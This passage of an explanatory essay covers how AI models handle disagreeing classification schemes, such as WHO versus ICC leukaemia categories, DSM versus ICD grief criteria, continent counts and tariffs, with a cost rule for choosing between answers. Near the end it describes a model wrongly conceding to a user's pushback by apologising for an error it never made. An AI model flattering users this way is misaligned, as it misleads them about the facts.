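| 14% | NPM1 mutation | AML with NPM1 mutation | AML with NPM1 mutation |

The first patient has MDS under WHO and something between MDS and leukaemia under the ICC. The second patient has leukaemia under WHO but not under the ICC, because 7% is below the ICC's minimum of 10%. A model therefore can't assume that either scheme always leads to an AML diagnosis more readily.

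In the top row, the two classifications differ only in wording. A model that checked for disagreement in the usual way, by comparing names, would flag that patient too, so it has to compare the rules.

The rows also leave out other facts about the patient, which often matter. If the first patient's marrow showed significant scarring, WHO would call the disease "MDS with increased blasts and fibrosis" instead. If the second patient had a persistently high count of monocytes, a type of white blood cell, the diagnosis under the ICC might be chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia rather than MDS.

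Reviews don't always state WHO's NPM1 rule the same way. Xiao and colleagues say it requires increased blasts, whereas *Research advances in the adjunctive diagnosis of acute myeloid leukemia* lists NPM1 under "No blast threshold". Under either version, a patient with an NPM1 mutation and 7% blasts has AML. The diagnosis could differ for a patient with 3% blasts, so a model should check WHO's own text in that case.

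A crosswalk between the two schemes needs care even for the first patient. WHO's "increased blasts-2" and the ICC's "MDS/AML" cover mostly the same people, but someone with 5–9% blasts in the *blood* belongs only to the WHO category, so in SKOS terms the two categories are a close match rather than an exact one.

### What the name can change

Some decisions depend on which name is used, even though the patient's cells are the same. According to *Comparative Analysis of AML Classification Systems* (Salman, 2024), the label "MDS/AML" lets patients join trials for either disease. This was part of the ICC's reasoning, since some people with 10–19% blasts may benefit from intensive AML treatment. WHO kept these patients under MDS to reduce the risk of overtreatment, but accepted that doctors may treat them as having AML when appropriate.

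The two groups agree more about treatment than their names for the diseases suggest. Both allow intensive treatment for the first patient, but they differ over which option the name should encourage. Xiao and colleagues advise doctors with cases like the second patient's to weigh the whole clinical picture and follow the patient closely, partly because counting blasts is somewhat subjective. A second pathologist might count 10% blasts where the first counted 7%, and the two schemes would then agree.

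Drug labels are a harder problem because most existing ones follow WHO's previous edition, from 2017. Under that edition, the first patient had "MDS with excess blasts-2" and the second also had MDS. It isn't clear how a label written in those terms applies to someone whose report says "MDS/AML", or to someone whose MDS has become AML only because WHO changed a rule.

Matos and Rego (2025), in *What Is Acute Myeloid Leukemia?*, call it "unacceptable" that one patient with one disease can receive two diagnoses. Xiao and colleagues are less critical, noting that experts sometimes get categories wrong and that two rival schemes let researchers find out which rules predict patients' outcomes. Their example is a supposedly low-risk subgroup of chronic myelomonocytic leukaemia that WHO introduced in its previous edition. Later evidence showed that the subgroup had little bearing on patients' prospects,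 and both new schemes dropped it. This is a good reason for researchers to accept two schemes for a while, but it does little for a patient who has to decide about treatment now.

### How many patients the schemes classify differently

Huber, Baer and colleagues sequenced samples from 717 patients with MDS and 734 with AML, all diagnosed under the 2017 WHO edition, and reclassified them under both new schemes (*AML classification in the year 2023*, 2023). The proportion of AML defined only by its appearance under the microscope fell from 13% to 5% under both schemes. "Myelodysplasia-related" AML, which follows MDS or shares genetic features with it, rose from 22% to 28% under WHO and to 26% under the ICC.

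Those totals are close, but as in the German survey of PTSD, two schemes can reach similar totals with different people. Both schemes dropped the separate category for AML with a mutation in the gene RUNX1. Of the patients who had been in it, 77% moved to the myelodysplasia-related type under WHO and 96% under the ICC. The ICC figure is probably higher because the ICC counts RUNX1 among the genes that define this type and WHO does not.

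Disagreement is much more common among patients with mutations in TP53, a gene that normally helps to suppress tumours. The review *TP53-Mutated Myeloid Neoplasms* cites a study of 603 such patients in which the schemes classified 407 (67.5%) differently, and a second study of 188 in which the figure was 64%. WHO has a TP53 category only for MDS, and only when the patient has lost both working copies of the gene. The ICC also has one for AML, and it accepts a mutation in a single copy when blasts are at 10% or more.

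A model shouldn't quote "two in three" as the rate of disagreement for blood cancers in general, because the study included only patients with mutations in TP53, a gene that the two schemes treat very differently. The figure does suggest that when a user mentions TP53, a model should assume the disease has a different name in each scheme until it has checked.

### How pathologists report the diagnosis

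Standard reporting forms could settle which classification to use by asking for only one, and one international form may do so. The International Collaboration on Cancer Reporting (ICCR) publishes templates that list what a pathology report should contain. In the draft of ICCR's *Myeloid and Mixed or Ambiguous Lineage Neoplasms* (2026), the pathologist picks the final diagnosis from a list that follows WHO's fifth edition. Someone filling in that form needs the WHO name, even though their country doesn't determine which scheme to use.

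But it is still a draft, and templates of this kind aren't always mandatory. The College of American Pathologists, for instance, recommends its *Myeloid and Mixed / Ambiguous Lineage Neoplasms* (2025) template for clinical care but doesn't require laboratories to use it for accreditation.

The clearest advice to give both names comes from Xiao and colleagues, who are specialists writing for themselves and not for a professional body. They want pathologists to report both diagnoses whenever the schemes differ, so that another hospital or a trial can use the report without reworking it. Their advice to others follows the same line:

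- Researchers should classify cases both ways, if only in a supplement.
- Trial sponsors should write entry criteria that work under both schemes.
- Regulators should put both diagnoses on drug labels.
- Clinicians should explain the two names to patients and consider the treatments open under each.

There are signs the split may not last. On 18 March 2026, experts held a Classification Advancement Meeting in Chicago. VJHemOnc's *Myeloid Monthly* (2026), a podcast for blood specialists, introduced its discussion of the meeting with the hope that the proceedings would lay the groundwork for a single system. Because this is a hope rather than an agreement, a model should keep treating both classifications as current, and check for news before saying that they are.

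### Answering the two patients

The wording of the user's report is often the best clue to which scheme it follows. "Increased blasts-2" is a WHO name from 2022, "MDS/AML" is an ICC name, and "excess blasts-2" comes from the 2017 WHO edition. "AML with NPM1 mutation" is little help on its own because the WHO and ICC schemes both have that category, but with 7% blasts it has to be the WHO diagnosis.

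Suppose the first patient writes, "My report says MDS-IB2 with 14% blasts, but another hospital called it MDS/AML. Has it turned into leukaemia?" A good answer would be, "The different name alone doesn't mean it has. Your report uses the WHO classification. The other current classification, the ICC, calls most cases with 10–19% blasts MDS/AML. Your haematologist can tell you whether both hospitals were looking at the same test result, and whether trials for either MDS or AML would be open to you."

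The model starts with the name on the report because the patient has to make sense of it. It doesn't rule out that the disease has progressed, since the second hospital may have taken a new sample. A second name that contains "AML" could well frighten someone, but this patient has already seen it and would have to guess what it meant if the model didn't mention the other scheme.

The second patient's doctor might ask a model for the diagnosis to put in a referral letter. Neither scheme has a better claim here, and they disagree about whether the patient has leukaemia, so the letter should give both diagnoses: "AML with NPM1 mutation (WHO, fifth edition); MDS with excess blasts (ICC). Marrow blasts 7%, NPM1 mutated." The blast count and mutation status are the most useful part because, like the stored HbA1c readings in New Zealand, they let the next reader reclassify the patient if a rule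 changes or the two schemes merge.

If the doctor is checking eligibility for a trial, the model should instead apply the scheme and edition that the trial's protocol specifies, even if that edition is old.

### Older names in models' answers

Models also use names that predate both schemes. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood disease. Each model had to request test results one at a time over three rounds and commit to a diagnosis in each round. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini then compared the diagnosis with a specialist's reference answer and voted on the score. A match or an accepted synonym scored 1, the right disease family without an important detail scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0.

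One case involved a 35-year-old man whose AML had returned. The reference diagnosis was "Relapsed AML with other defined genetic alterations (WHO 2022)", along with a blood clot in the lungs and heart failure. Two models gave a FAB category in the final round, with Arcee Trinity answering "M4/M5 AML" and Grok 4 answering "AML-M5". FAB dates from 1976 and sorts AML into types M0 to M7 by how the cells look and take up stains, so these labels leave out the genetics.

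Both answers scored 0.5, and the researchers mentioned the old FAB label in their comments on each. But the label can't fully explain the scores. Arcee Trinity also missed the relapse and the clot, and Grok 4 added a clotting disorder that wasn't in the reference. Gemini 3 Flash used no FAB label and correctly identified the relapse and the mutation, but it also scored 0.5.

The researchers picked these answers as illustrations. They call outdated classifications a common failure but don't count them, so it's unclear how many of the final round's 295 partially correct diagnoses (out of 630) involved an old name. A FAB label isn't always a mistake, since some AML trials were still recording it in 2024, but for this patient it was at best incomplete.

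In another case, Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed "MDS-EB2", short for the 2017 category "excess blasts-2". The answer scored 0 because the patient had relapsed AML, so the current WHO name for that category would also have been wrong. The comment doesn't mention that "MDS-EB2" was out of date.

The reference answer for a 27-year-old woman is "AML with mutated TP53 (WHO 2022)", but according to Xiao and colleagues' comparison, that category exists only in the ICC. WHO classifies most such patients under myelodysplasia-related AML. A model that gave her correct WHO diagnosis could therefore lose marks.

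## Choosing between one scheme, several schemes and a question back

The pupil in Córdoba needed one list of continents, the doctor writing a referral letter needed two diagnoses, and an importer who doesn't mention a country has to be asked for one before a model can look up the tariff. Each of these responses has advantages, and so does always using the same scheme. The best choice depends mostly on how likely the model is to pick the wrong scheme and how much that mistake would harm the user.

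### One scheme for everyone

If an AI has a fixed default scheme, two colleagues who ask it about a blood pressure of 134/84 get the same answer. That answer can be a single word, and a tester needs only one answer key.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a general case for defaults in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A default is the model's "best guess" when neither the user nor the product's developer has stated a preference. OpenAI values defaults because people can predict them, but it also lets users and developers override them, so its argument doesn't support keeping to one scheme when a user asks for another.

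Institutions that keep records have a stronger reason to insist on one scheme. In England, for example, the NHS requires ICD-10 codes, and everyone who works with those codes has to use the same revision. A model built for NHS coders can safely use that scheme alone.

A public chatbot has users from all over the world, and a fixed default favours those who learned that scheme. Suppose 80% of the people who ask about continents in English learned that there are seven. If a model always answers "seven", the same 20% will always get an answer that doesn't match what they were taught.

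One argument for a default is that some scheme has to come first, even in a list. A default does little harm if the answer names it and the user can convert the answer to another scheme. A pupil in Buenos Aires who reads "seven, counting North and South America separately" can easily work out that counting them as one gives six. But a patient with complex PTSD under ICD-11 can't tell from that label whether they have PTSD under DSM-5-TR, because the DSM also requires symptoms that ICD-11 doesn't.

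### Several schemes side by side

Xiao and colleagues, the blood specialists, want pathologists to report both diagnoses whenever the WHO and ICC categories differ. Similarly, OpenAI currently advises its model to cover all interpretations of an ambiguous request if possible, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

An answer that gives several schemes doesn't depend on a guess about the user. It is still useful if the user forwards it to someone in another country or hospital, and it shows that there was a choice of scheme.

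Listing several schemes makes an answer longer. Zhang and colleagues counted five sets of cut-offs for prediabetes, and few people with a single blood test want to read about all five. Less obviously, a list can create false balance. In a dispute about facts, false balance means treating a wrong claim as a serious rival to a right one. Here, everything in the list may be true, but the user may still infer that all the schemes apply equally to their case. If a clinician in Boston asks about an insurance claim and the model gives DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 equal space, the clinician may think that either will do.

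The model can reduce both problems by leaving out schemes that are no longer in force and grouping those that agree. Each set of cut-offs either puts a reading of 104 in the prediabetes range or doesn't, so the answer needs only two groups. The model can also say when each scheme applies, so that the clinician in Boston can see that the American claim depends on the DSM. But if the user doesn't know which scheme to use and the model can't determine it, a list still leaves the user to choose.

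### The scheme that fits the user

The benchmarks *MAPLE* and *Location Not Found* both assume that the right answer may depend on the user's locale. If a model has good evidence of that locale, it can give the user one short answer they can use straight away.

OpenAI also wants its models to use the information they have about a user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec in which a user wants to compare job offers. The model may take into account that the user has said they like predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets the user correct it.

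This approach is weak because the model has to guess. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or what they will do with the answer. A model that takes Spanish as a sign of Latin American schooling will tell the child in Texas that there are six continents. If the model doesn't mention the guess, neither the child nor the parents will know why the teacher marked the answer wrong.

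The condition in the job example answers much of this objection. If the model says, "Because you mentioned a clinic in Dublin, I've used the European guideline," a user who was only visiting Dublin can correct it. This works less well if the user doesn't know which guideline their doctor follows, because they can't tell whether the model's assumption is right.

### A question back

Asking is the only way for a model to know, rather than guess, which scheme the user needs. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both recommended asking in some circumstances. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". One of the principles for choosing between possible responses in Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) favours the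 response that asks for clarification when the model is unsure.

But asking a question delays the answer, and the user may not reply or may not know what to say. Someone who wants to settle a bet about continents will probably find "Which country did you go to school in?" more annoying than useful.

OpenAI seems to think its users want fewer interruptions. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) present GPT-5.4 as a model that gets work done "with less back and forth" and GPT-5.3 Instant as one that adds fewer unnecessary caveats. OpenAI says the GPT-5.3 change reflects user feedback, but the notes don't report how users respond to a question about their country or insurer, so they are weak evidence of how much such a question inconveniences users.

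A model can get the user's input without stopping its work. According to the same notes, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan before it answers, so that the user can redirect it while it works. A plan that included "I'll use the current US tariff" would give a Canadian importer a chance to object. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, an article about a model released in November 2026, describes a tool developers can add that lets the model ask a question and continue any work that doesn't depend on the reply. For an import, it could draft the description of the goods until the user names the destination country.

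For long tasks, the guide also recommends that the model make reasonable assumptions that are easy to reverse, state them and keep going. It should stop only if it's blocked, the task changes substantially or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. By that standard, a model could assume a tariff when drafting a duty estimate but should ask before filing a customs declaration.

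### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, listed no later version as of 24 November. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Instructions often don't cover the choice of classification, because few users know that there is more than one.

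In the new version, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes: following instructions only literally and, in a passage that thezvi quotes, privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model comes close to the second mistake when it silently picks a scheme because it has decided what the user must mean.

In one of several OpenAI examples about whether to ask, a user tells the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby. The model can see an old email in which the user told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant, mention the email and, before ordering, ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It considers it bad to order without regard to the allergy or to add the note without asking. Thezvi finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, but agrees with the broader point.

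In another example, a user once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that if this person later wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question and then order it if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask anything. So OpenAI wants the model to ask only when the user's reply could resolve a doubt that affects what the model does. This is also a sensible test for questions about classification schemes.

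OpenAI's Model Spec makes its rule on objectivity harder to override than its guideline on assumptions. For the February 2025 version, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline but an objective point of view as a user-level rule. OpenAI explained in the October 2025 version that context alone can override a guideline, while only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. So if an impatient user writes "just the number", the model has a reason to skip the clarifying question but still has no reason to slant the answer.

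In the current version, when a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should still report what both supporters and critics say. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae reports that the model must not infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they want to hear.

This makes it harder to fit the scheme to the user. In its own consumer products, OpenAI doesn't let localization override anything above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. If the number of continents qualified as a matter of objectivity, a model could answer "six" only when the pupil in Córdoba explicitly asked for the Argentine convention.

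That reading seems too strict. The Democrat and a Republican need the same account of the decision. Pupils in Córdoba and Leeds need different answers because their teachers will mark by different conventions, not because the pupils would like to hear different things. The rule should still apply where a classification takes sides in a dispute, as with Argentina's claim to part of Antarctica.

The examples that thezvi, Infobae and Clubic report concern jobs, food, travel, invoices and politics. None of the examples is about two official classifications, so a developer has to work out how the principles apply to a tariff or a psychiatric manual.

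Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* mainly for Claude itself. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more of the choice between schemes to the model's judgement. That may suit unusual cases, but it gives a tester less to check an answer against. Anthropic's 2023 list of principles is more specific. Besides the principle about clarification, it includes one that favours the most unbiased and objective response on any topic, though it's not obvious whether "seven continents" or "six" would be less biased.

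Guidance of either kind describes what a company intends, and its models may behave differently, as Anthropic acknowledges about Claude. OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of its Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are averages over the whole document, so a model could score well and still rarely ask a question when it should. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

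### A rule for comparing the costs

The four responses are easier to compare if each has an estimated cost. The rule below is for disagreement cases only and uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the likeliest scheme is the right one for this user.
- *W* is the cost to the user of an answer under the wrong scheme, if the answer doesn't name the scheme.
- *w* is the cost of the same mistake if the answer does name it. This is lower because some users will notice.
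- *c* is the cost of the label, which is a few extra words to read.
- *L* is the cost of listing several schemes.
- *Q* is the cost of asking a question.

The expected cost of each response is then:

- unlabelled default: (1 − *p*)*W*
- labelled default: *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*
- several schemes: *L*
- a question back: *Q*

The model should choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Fitting the scheme to the user doesn't have a separate line because its effect is already included in *p*. For a fixed default, *p* depends on the general population of users, but a model that uses clues from the user can often find a scheme with a higher *p*.

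A labelled default is best when a mistake would do little harm or the model is fairly sure which scheme to use. If a mistake would do serious harm and the model is unsure, it should list the schemes if there are only a few, and ask the user which one to use if there are too many to list.

### Continents, an insurance claim and a tariff

The values in these three cases are illustrative. One unit is the harm of giving a pupil the wrong number of continents without a label, and *c* is 0.05 throughout.

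In the first case, someone asks in English how many continents there are and gives no other clue. In the second, someone bereaved eight months ago is filling in an insurance claim and asks whether their condition counts as prolonged grief disorder, but doesn't mention their country or the manual their insurer uses. In the third, someone asks how a tariff classifies fresh tomatoes and doesn't say which country they are importing them into.

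| Case | *p* | *W* | *w* | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Insurance claim | 0.6 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Tariff | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 3 |

These are the expected costs, with the lowest in bold:

| Case | Unlabelled default | Labelled default | Several schemes | Question back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents | 0.20 | **0.09** | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Insurance claim | 20.00 | 6.05 | **2.00** | 3.00 |
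| Tariff | 35.00 | 10.55 | 20.00 | **3.00** |

For continents, the labelled default has a penalty of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.09. The penalty for asking a question would be more than ten times as large, because the question would annoy everyone to help the one person in five who learned a different number of continents.

The insurance claim has the same four options but much higher stakes. Even with a label, a 40% chance of using the wrong manual gives an expected loss of about 6. There are only two current manuals, so the model can give both time limits in a few lines and tell the user to check which manual the insurer accepts.

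Listing the tariff classifications wouldn't help, because the list might have to include every country the user could be importing into. Asking "Which country are you importing the tomatoes into?" takes one line, and most importers can answer immediately.

### Which estimates change the result

Nobody can measure all six quantities precisely, so it matters how far an estimate can be wrong before another response becomes cheaper. Changing one at a time gives these limits:

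| Case | Best response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Continents | Labelled default | *p* above 0.94 favours no label; *L* below 0.09 favours a list |
| Insurance claim | Several schemes | *p* above 0.87 favours a labelled default; *L* above 3 or *Q* below 2 favours a question |
| Tariff | Question back | *p* above 0.80 or *Q* above 10.55 favours a labelled default; *L* below 3 favours a list |

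The insurance result is the least secure because *L* and *Q* are so close. If the user also had to consider ICD-10, adding it to the list might raise *L* from 2 to 4, and the model should then ask. If the user mentioned an American insurer, *p* might rise to 0.95. The expected loss from the labelled default would then be 0.80, and the model could answer under DSM-5-TR alone.

The tariff result is more robust. The model should answer without asking only if its probability for the country is above 80%, and here it starts at 30%. But if the question comes from a program that classifies thousands of shipments overnight, nobody is there to reply, so *Q* is in effect very high. The labelled default is then the best option, and the program should mark those entries for someone to check.

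*W* has little influence. In the insurance and tariff cases, doubling it changes nothing, because the unlabelled default was already the worst response. *w* matters more, and it depends on whether people read the label. If nobody noticed the words "as schools in most English-speaking countries teach", a labelled mistake would be as bad as an unlabelled one. In the continents case, the label is worth including as long as *w* is below 0.75.

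Adding a second sentence about schools that teach six is like using a longer label. If it raised *c* from 0.05 to 0.08, it would be worthwhile only if it brought *w* below 0.05. This seems possible, since an Argentine reader would see the number they were taught in the answer.

### Where the rule needs care

An average can hide which people a response serves badly. In the continents case, *p* is 0.8 over everyone who asks in English, but zero for those who learned six. For them, the loss is 1 from an unlabelled "seven", 0.25 from a labelled one and 0.30 from a list of every scheme, so the labelled default is still the best response. In the insurance case, the loss for people whose insurer uses the other manual is 15.05 from a labelled default but 2 from a list, which is another reason to give both.

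A small chance of serious harm can also outweigh a high *p*. Suppose there is a 99% chance that someone asking whether peanuts are nuts wants the answer for a biology quiz, and a 1% chance that they are cooking for someone with an allergy. If a labelled botanical answer would cause a loss of 1,000 in the allergy case, its expected loss is just over 10. Adding a sentence to warn that people with a nut allergy may react to peanuts might cause a loss of 0.3. The model should include the warning even though nearly everyone who asks can ignore it.

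The formula for a question assumes that the user can answer it. When a user can't, asking gains nothing and the model still has to choose a scheme. If *r* is the share of users who don't know the answer, asking and then falling back on a labelled default in the tariff case gives a loss of 3 + 10.55*r*. This is lower than the loss from going straight to the default unless *r* is above about 72%. Most importers know where their goods are going, but far fewer patients know which psychiatric manual their insurer uses, so the true loss from asking in the insurance case is probably higher than 3. Some patients also won't know which line of a list applies to them, so an answer that gives a list has to say where to check.

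A company could replace many of these guesses with data from its own product. It could estimate *p* by asking a sample of users which country or manual they had in mind. It could estimate *Q* by randomly giving some users a question and others a labelled default, then comparing how many gave up and how many ended with the right category. Testing the default with and without the label would show how much the label reduces the harm of a wrong scheme. Measuring only how many users like each answer would be a mistake, because someone given a short, confident answer under the wrong scheme may be satisfied until the insurer rejects the claim.

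## Wording the answer and handling disagreement from the user

After a model decides whether to respond with one scheme, several schemes or a clarifying question, it has to word the response so that the user can correct a wrong guess.

### A labelled default in one sentence

Suppose a user in Chicago asks whether a fasting glucose of 104 mg/dL is prediabetes. One sentence is enough:

> Yes, under the American Diabetes Association's 2026 criteria, a fasting glucose of 104 mg/dL is in the prediabetes range (100–125).

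This wording names the authority because few patients would know the criteria by any other name. For a scheme with a familiar name, such as DSM-5-TR, that name is enough. The year shows which edition the model used. The authority and year are in the same sentence as the category, so they stay with it if the user copies the sentence into an email. The model can leave out WHO's range, the history of the cut-off and the other tests for prediabetes.

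The poor version is "Yes, that's prediabetes." If this user later reads that WHO's range starts at 110, they won't be able to tell why the two answers differ. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) treats a similar omission as a violation. In its example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. According to OpenAI, giving only the kilometres "misleads the user". That answer at least shows its unit, whereas the unlabelled "yes" doesn't show which classification it uses.

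A general caveat such as "definitions may vary" is a weak substitute for naming the classification scheme. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI advice, found that participants generally considered the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw, with trust averaging 3.94 out of 5. The study didn't test labels that name a scheme, but these at least give the reader something to look up.

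A label also shouldn't make the answer sound doubtful. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Neutral wording led more of them to change sides than hedged wording did. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so hedging made those correct answers less persuasive. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of cases, but from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2%, which shows that some misunderstood the response. Moving away was more likely when the response was hedged. "Under the American criteria, yes" is therefore better than "it could possibly be considered prediabetes".

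Hedging helps when the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how people judged an AI's messages about placing puzzle pieces. Participants accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic, 57.1% when they described the move, and 36.4% when they were hedged. A label is most like a message that describes the move, since it tells the user what the model has done.

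If the model is unsure which country the user is in, it should hedge that guess, for example by saying "I'm assuming you're in the United States," and state the category without hedging. This may not make people check the answer, though. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and warns that such cues may not help them find errors.

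### Two schemes side by side

For the insurance claim from someone bereaved eight months ago, who names no country or manual, a good answer begins with the point on which the manuals differ:

> It depends on which manual your insurer uses. For adults, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR requires at least 12 months since the death, so you wouldn't qualify yet. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires grief lasting more than six months, so you might qualify if a clinician finds that you meet the other requirements. Your insurer can tell you which manual it accepts.

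Each line has the scheme, its authority, the rule and the result for this user. "ICD-11" already specifies the revision, so it needs no date. The model can omit requirements the manuals share and any scheme the insurer is unlikely to use.

The poor version is a lecture that might start with ICD-10, go through both current manuals' symptom lists and reach the time limits in the fourth paragraph. It is all true, but the user may never find the part that affects the claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, found the same problem with corrections. The responses averaged 46.7 lines, and the model's disagreement typically took up two or three of them.

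Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to pair each interpretation of a question with its own answer. One of their examples asks which other state ruled Silesia. A conventional long answer names three rulers in one sentence, so the reader has to work out which ruler belongs to which interpretation. Their format puts each ruler beside its interpretation. They allow up to five pairs and suggest that a clarifying question may be better beyond that. Their evaluation mainly measured how many valid answers the model covered, so it doesn't show whether people find the answer they need more easily.

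Showing a disagreement can also leave people feeling less informed. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, 89.3% of participants said they had enough information when an AI summary and customer reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. Shoppers had no simple way to find out which source was right. The person with the insurance claim can ask the insurer, so the last line of the answer is worth keeping.

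### A provisional answer and one question

Sometimes the model has a likely scheme but a short reply from the user could change the result. Suppose a user writes in English that their HbA1c is 5.8% and asks whether that is prediabetes:

> Yes, 5.8% is in the prediabetes range (5.7–6.4%) under the American Diabetes Association's criteria. In Canada, for example, the range starts at 6.0%, so your result would be below it. Which country are you being treated in?

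The answer comes first, so an American can stop reading after one sentence. Most patients know what the question asks for, and the Canadian example shows why it matters. The model should cut any question whose answer wouldn't change the category, such as one about the user's age or how they feel about the result.

The answer "It depends on which criteria your doctor uses" is accurate but poor, because it gives the user no category, no range to compare with the result and nothing to reply to.

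Models don't reliably ask for clarification, even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (*Knowing but Not Showing*, 2026) found that models often recognised ambiguity when told to look for it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when just asked the question. Giving them retrieved documents made clarifying questions even rarer.

Asking also has a less obvious drawback, which is that users may check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the AI asked two questions before it answered. These participants were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 for the others. They accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. Their acceptance rate was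 60% when the mistake concerned something the AI had asked about and 43% when it concerned something else.

In that experiment the questions came before any answer, so the result applies mostly to what the model writes after the user replies. A user who says "Canada" may assume that the next answer is entirely right for Canada. The model could still use an outdated Canadian range, and the user would be less likely to notice. The second answer therefore needs a label as much as the first did: "Under Diabetes Canada's criteria, 5.8% is below the prediabetes range, which starts at 6.0%."

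### Keeping to one scheme in a conversation

A model that has told a user there are seven continents may next have to rank them by area. It should use the same seven. These are approximate areas in millions of square kilometres:

| Rank | Seven continents | Area | Six, with one America | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asia | 44.6 | Asia | 44.6 |
| 2 | Africa | 30.4 | America | 42.0 |
| 3 | North America | 24.2 | Africa | 30.4 |
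| 4 | South America | 17.8 | Antarctica | 14.2 |
| 5 | Antarctica | 14.2 | Europe | 10.0 |
| 6 | Europe | 10.0 | Oceania | 8.5 |
| 7 | Australia | 7.7 | | |

If the model ranks "Asia, America, Africa", the user can see that the list no longer has seven entries. A follow-up that asks only for the second largest is riskier, because the user may not notice if the model switches from "Africa" to "America" without saying so.

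Adding up the areas can reveal some lists that mix the two schemes. The seven continents total about 149 million square kilometres, roughly all the land on Earth. A list that includes both "America" and "South America" counts South America's 17.8 million square kilometres twice. The six-continent total is slightly higher, at 149.7 million, because Oceania includes islands that the figure for Australia leaves out.

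The model should sometimes switch schemes during a conversation. If the user mentions after two answers that they are at school in Córdoba, Argentina, the model should change to the Argentine list and say so: "Since you're at school in Argentina, I'll switch to the six continents usually taught there. Asia is still the largest, but America is now second and Africa third." The model also has to correct any earlier answer that the switch changes, such as the ranking in this example. It doesn't need to revisit answers that are the same under both schemes.

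### When the user says "No, there are six"

A user who has been told "seven" may reply, "No, there are six." Before it concedes or insists, the model should compare the claim with the schemes in force:

1. **The user is right under the scheme the model used.** The model has made an ordinary mistake and should correct it. For example, it may have given 140/90 as the current American threshold for hypertension when the user correctly says 130/80.
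2. **The user is right under another recognised scheme.** The model should name both schemes and explain how they differ.
3. **No recognised scheme supports the claim.** The model should keep its answer and give the reason.

Another scheme counts six continents, so a good reply would be, "Six is right if you count North and South America as one continent, as many schools in Latin America do. I counted them separately, as schools in England and the United States do. If this is for school, I'd use the number your course teaches." If the user had mentioned Russia, the model should have instead explained the six-continent scheme that combines Europe and Asia.

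When an Argentine user who learned at school that there are six continents objects to an answer of seven, conceding and insisting are both easy mistakes. Replying "You're right, I apologise, there are six continents" admits to an error the model didn't make, and the new answer still doesn't name the classification scheme it follows. Replying "No, there are seven" implies that the user's school was wrong.

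Suppose a user has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL and says, "No, that's only prediabetes." Neither the American nor the WHO scheme supports this, so the model shouldn't look for a compromise. It could reply, "No, 130 is in the diabetes range, which starts at 126 under both the American and WHO criteria. Your doctor can tell you whether you need a second test."

The direct "no" has some experimental support. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 people rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only responses that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, the only wording with a significant effect affirmed the statement first and then disagreed indirectly. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared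 with 28.7% after indirect disagreement.

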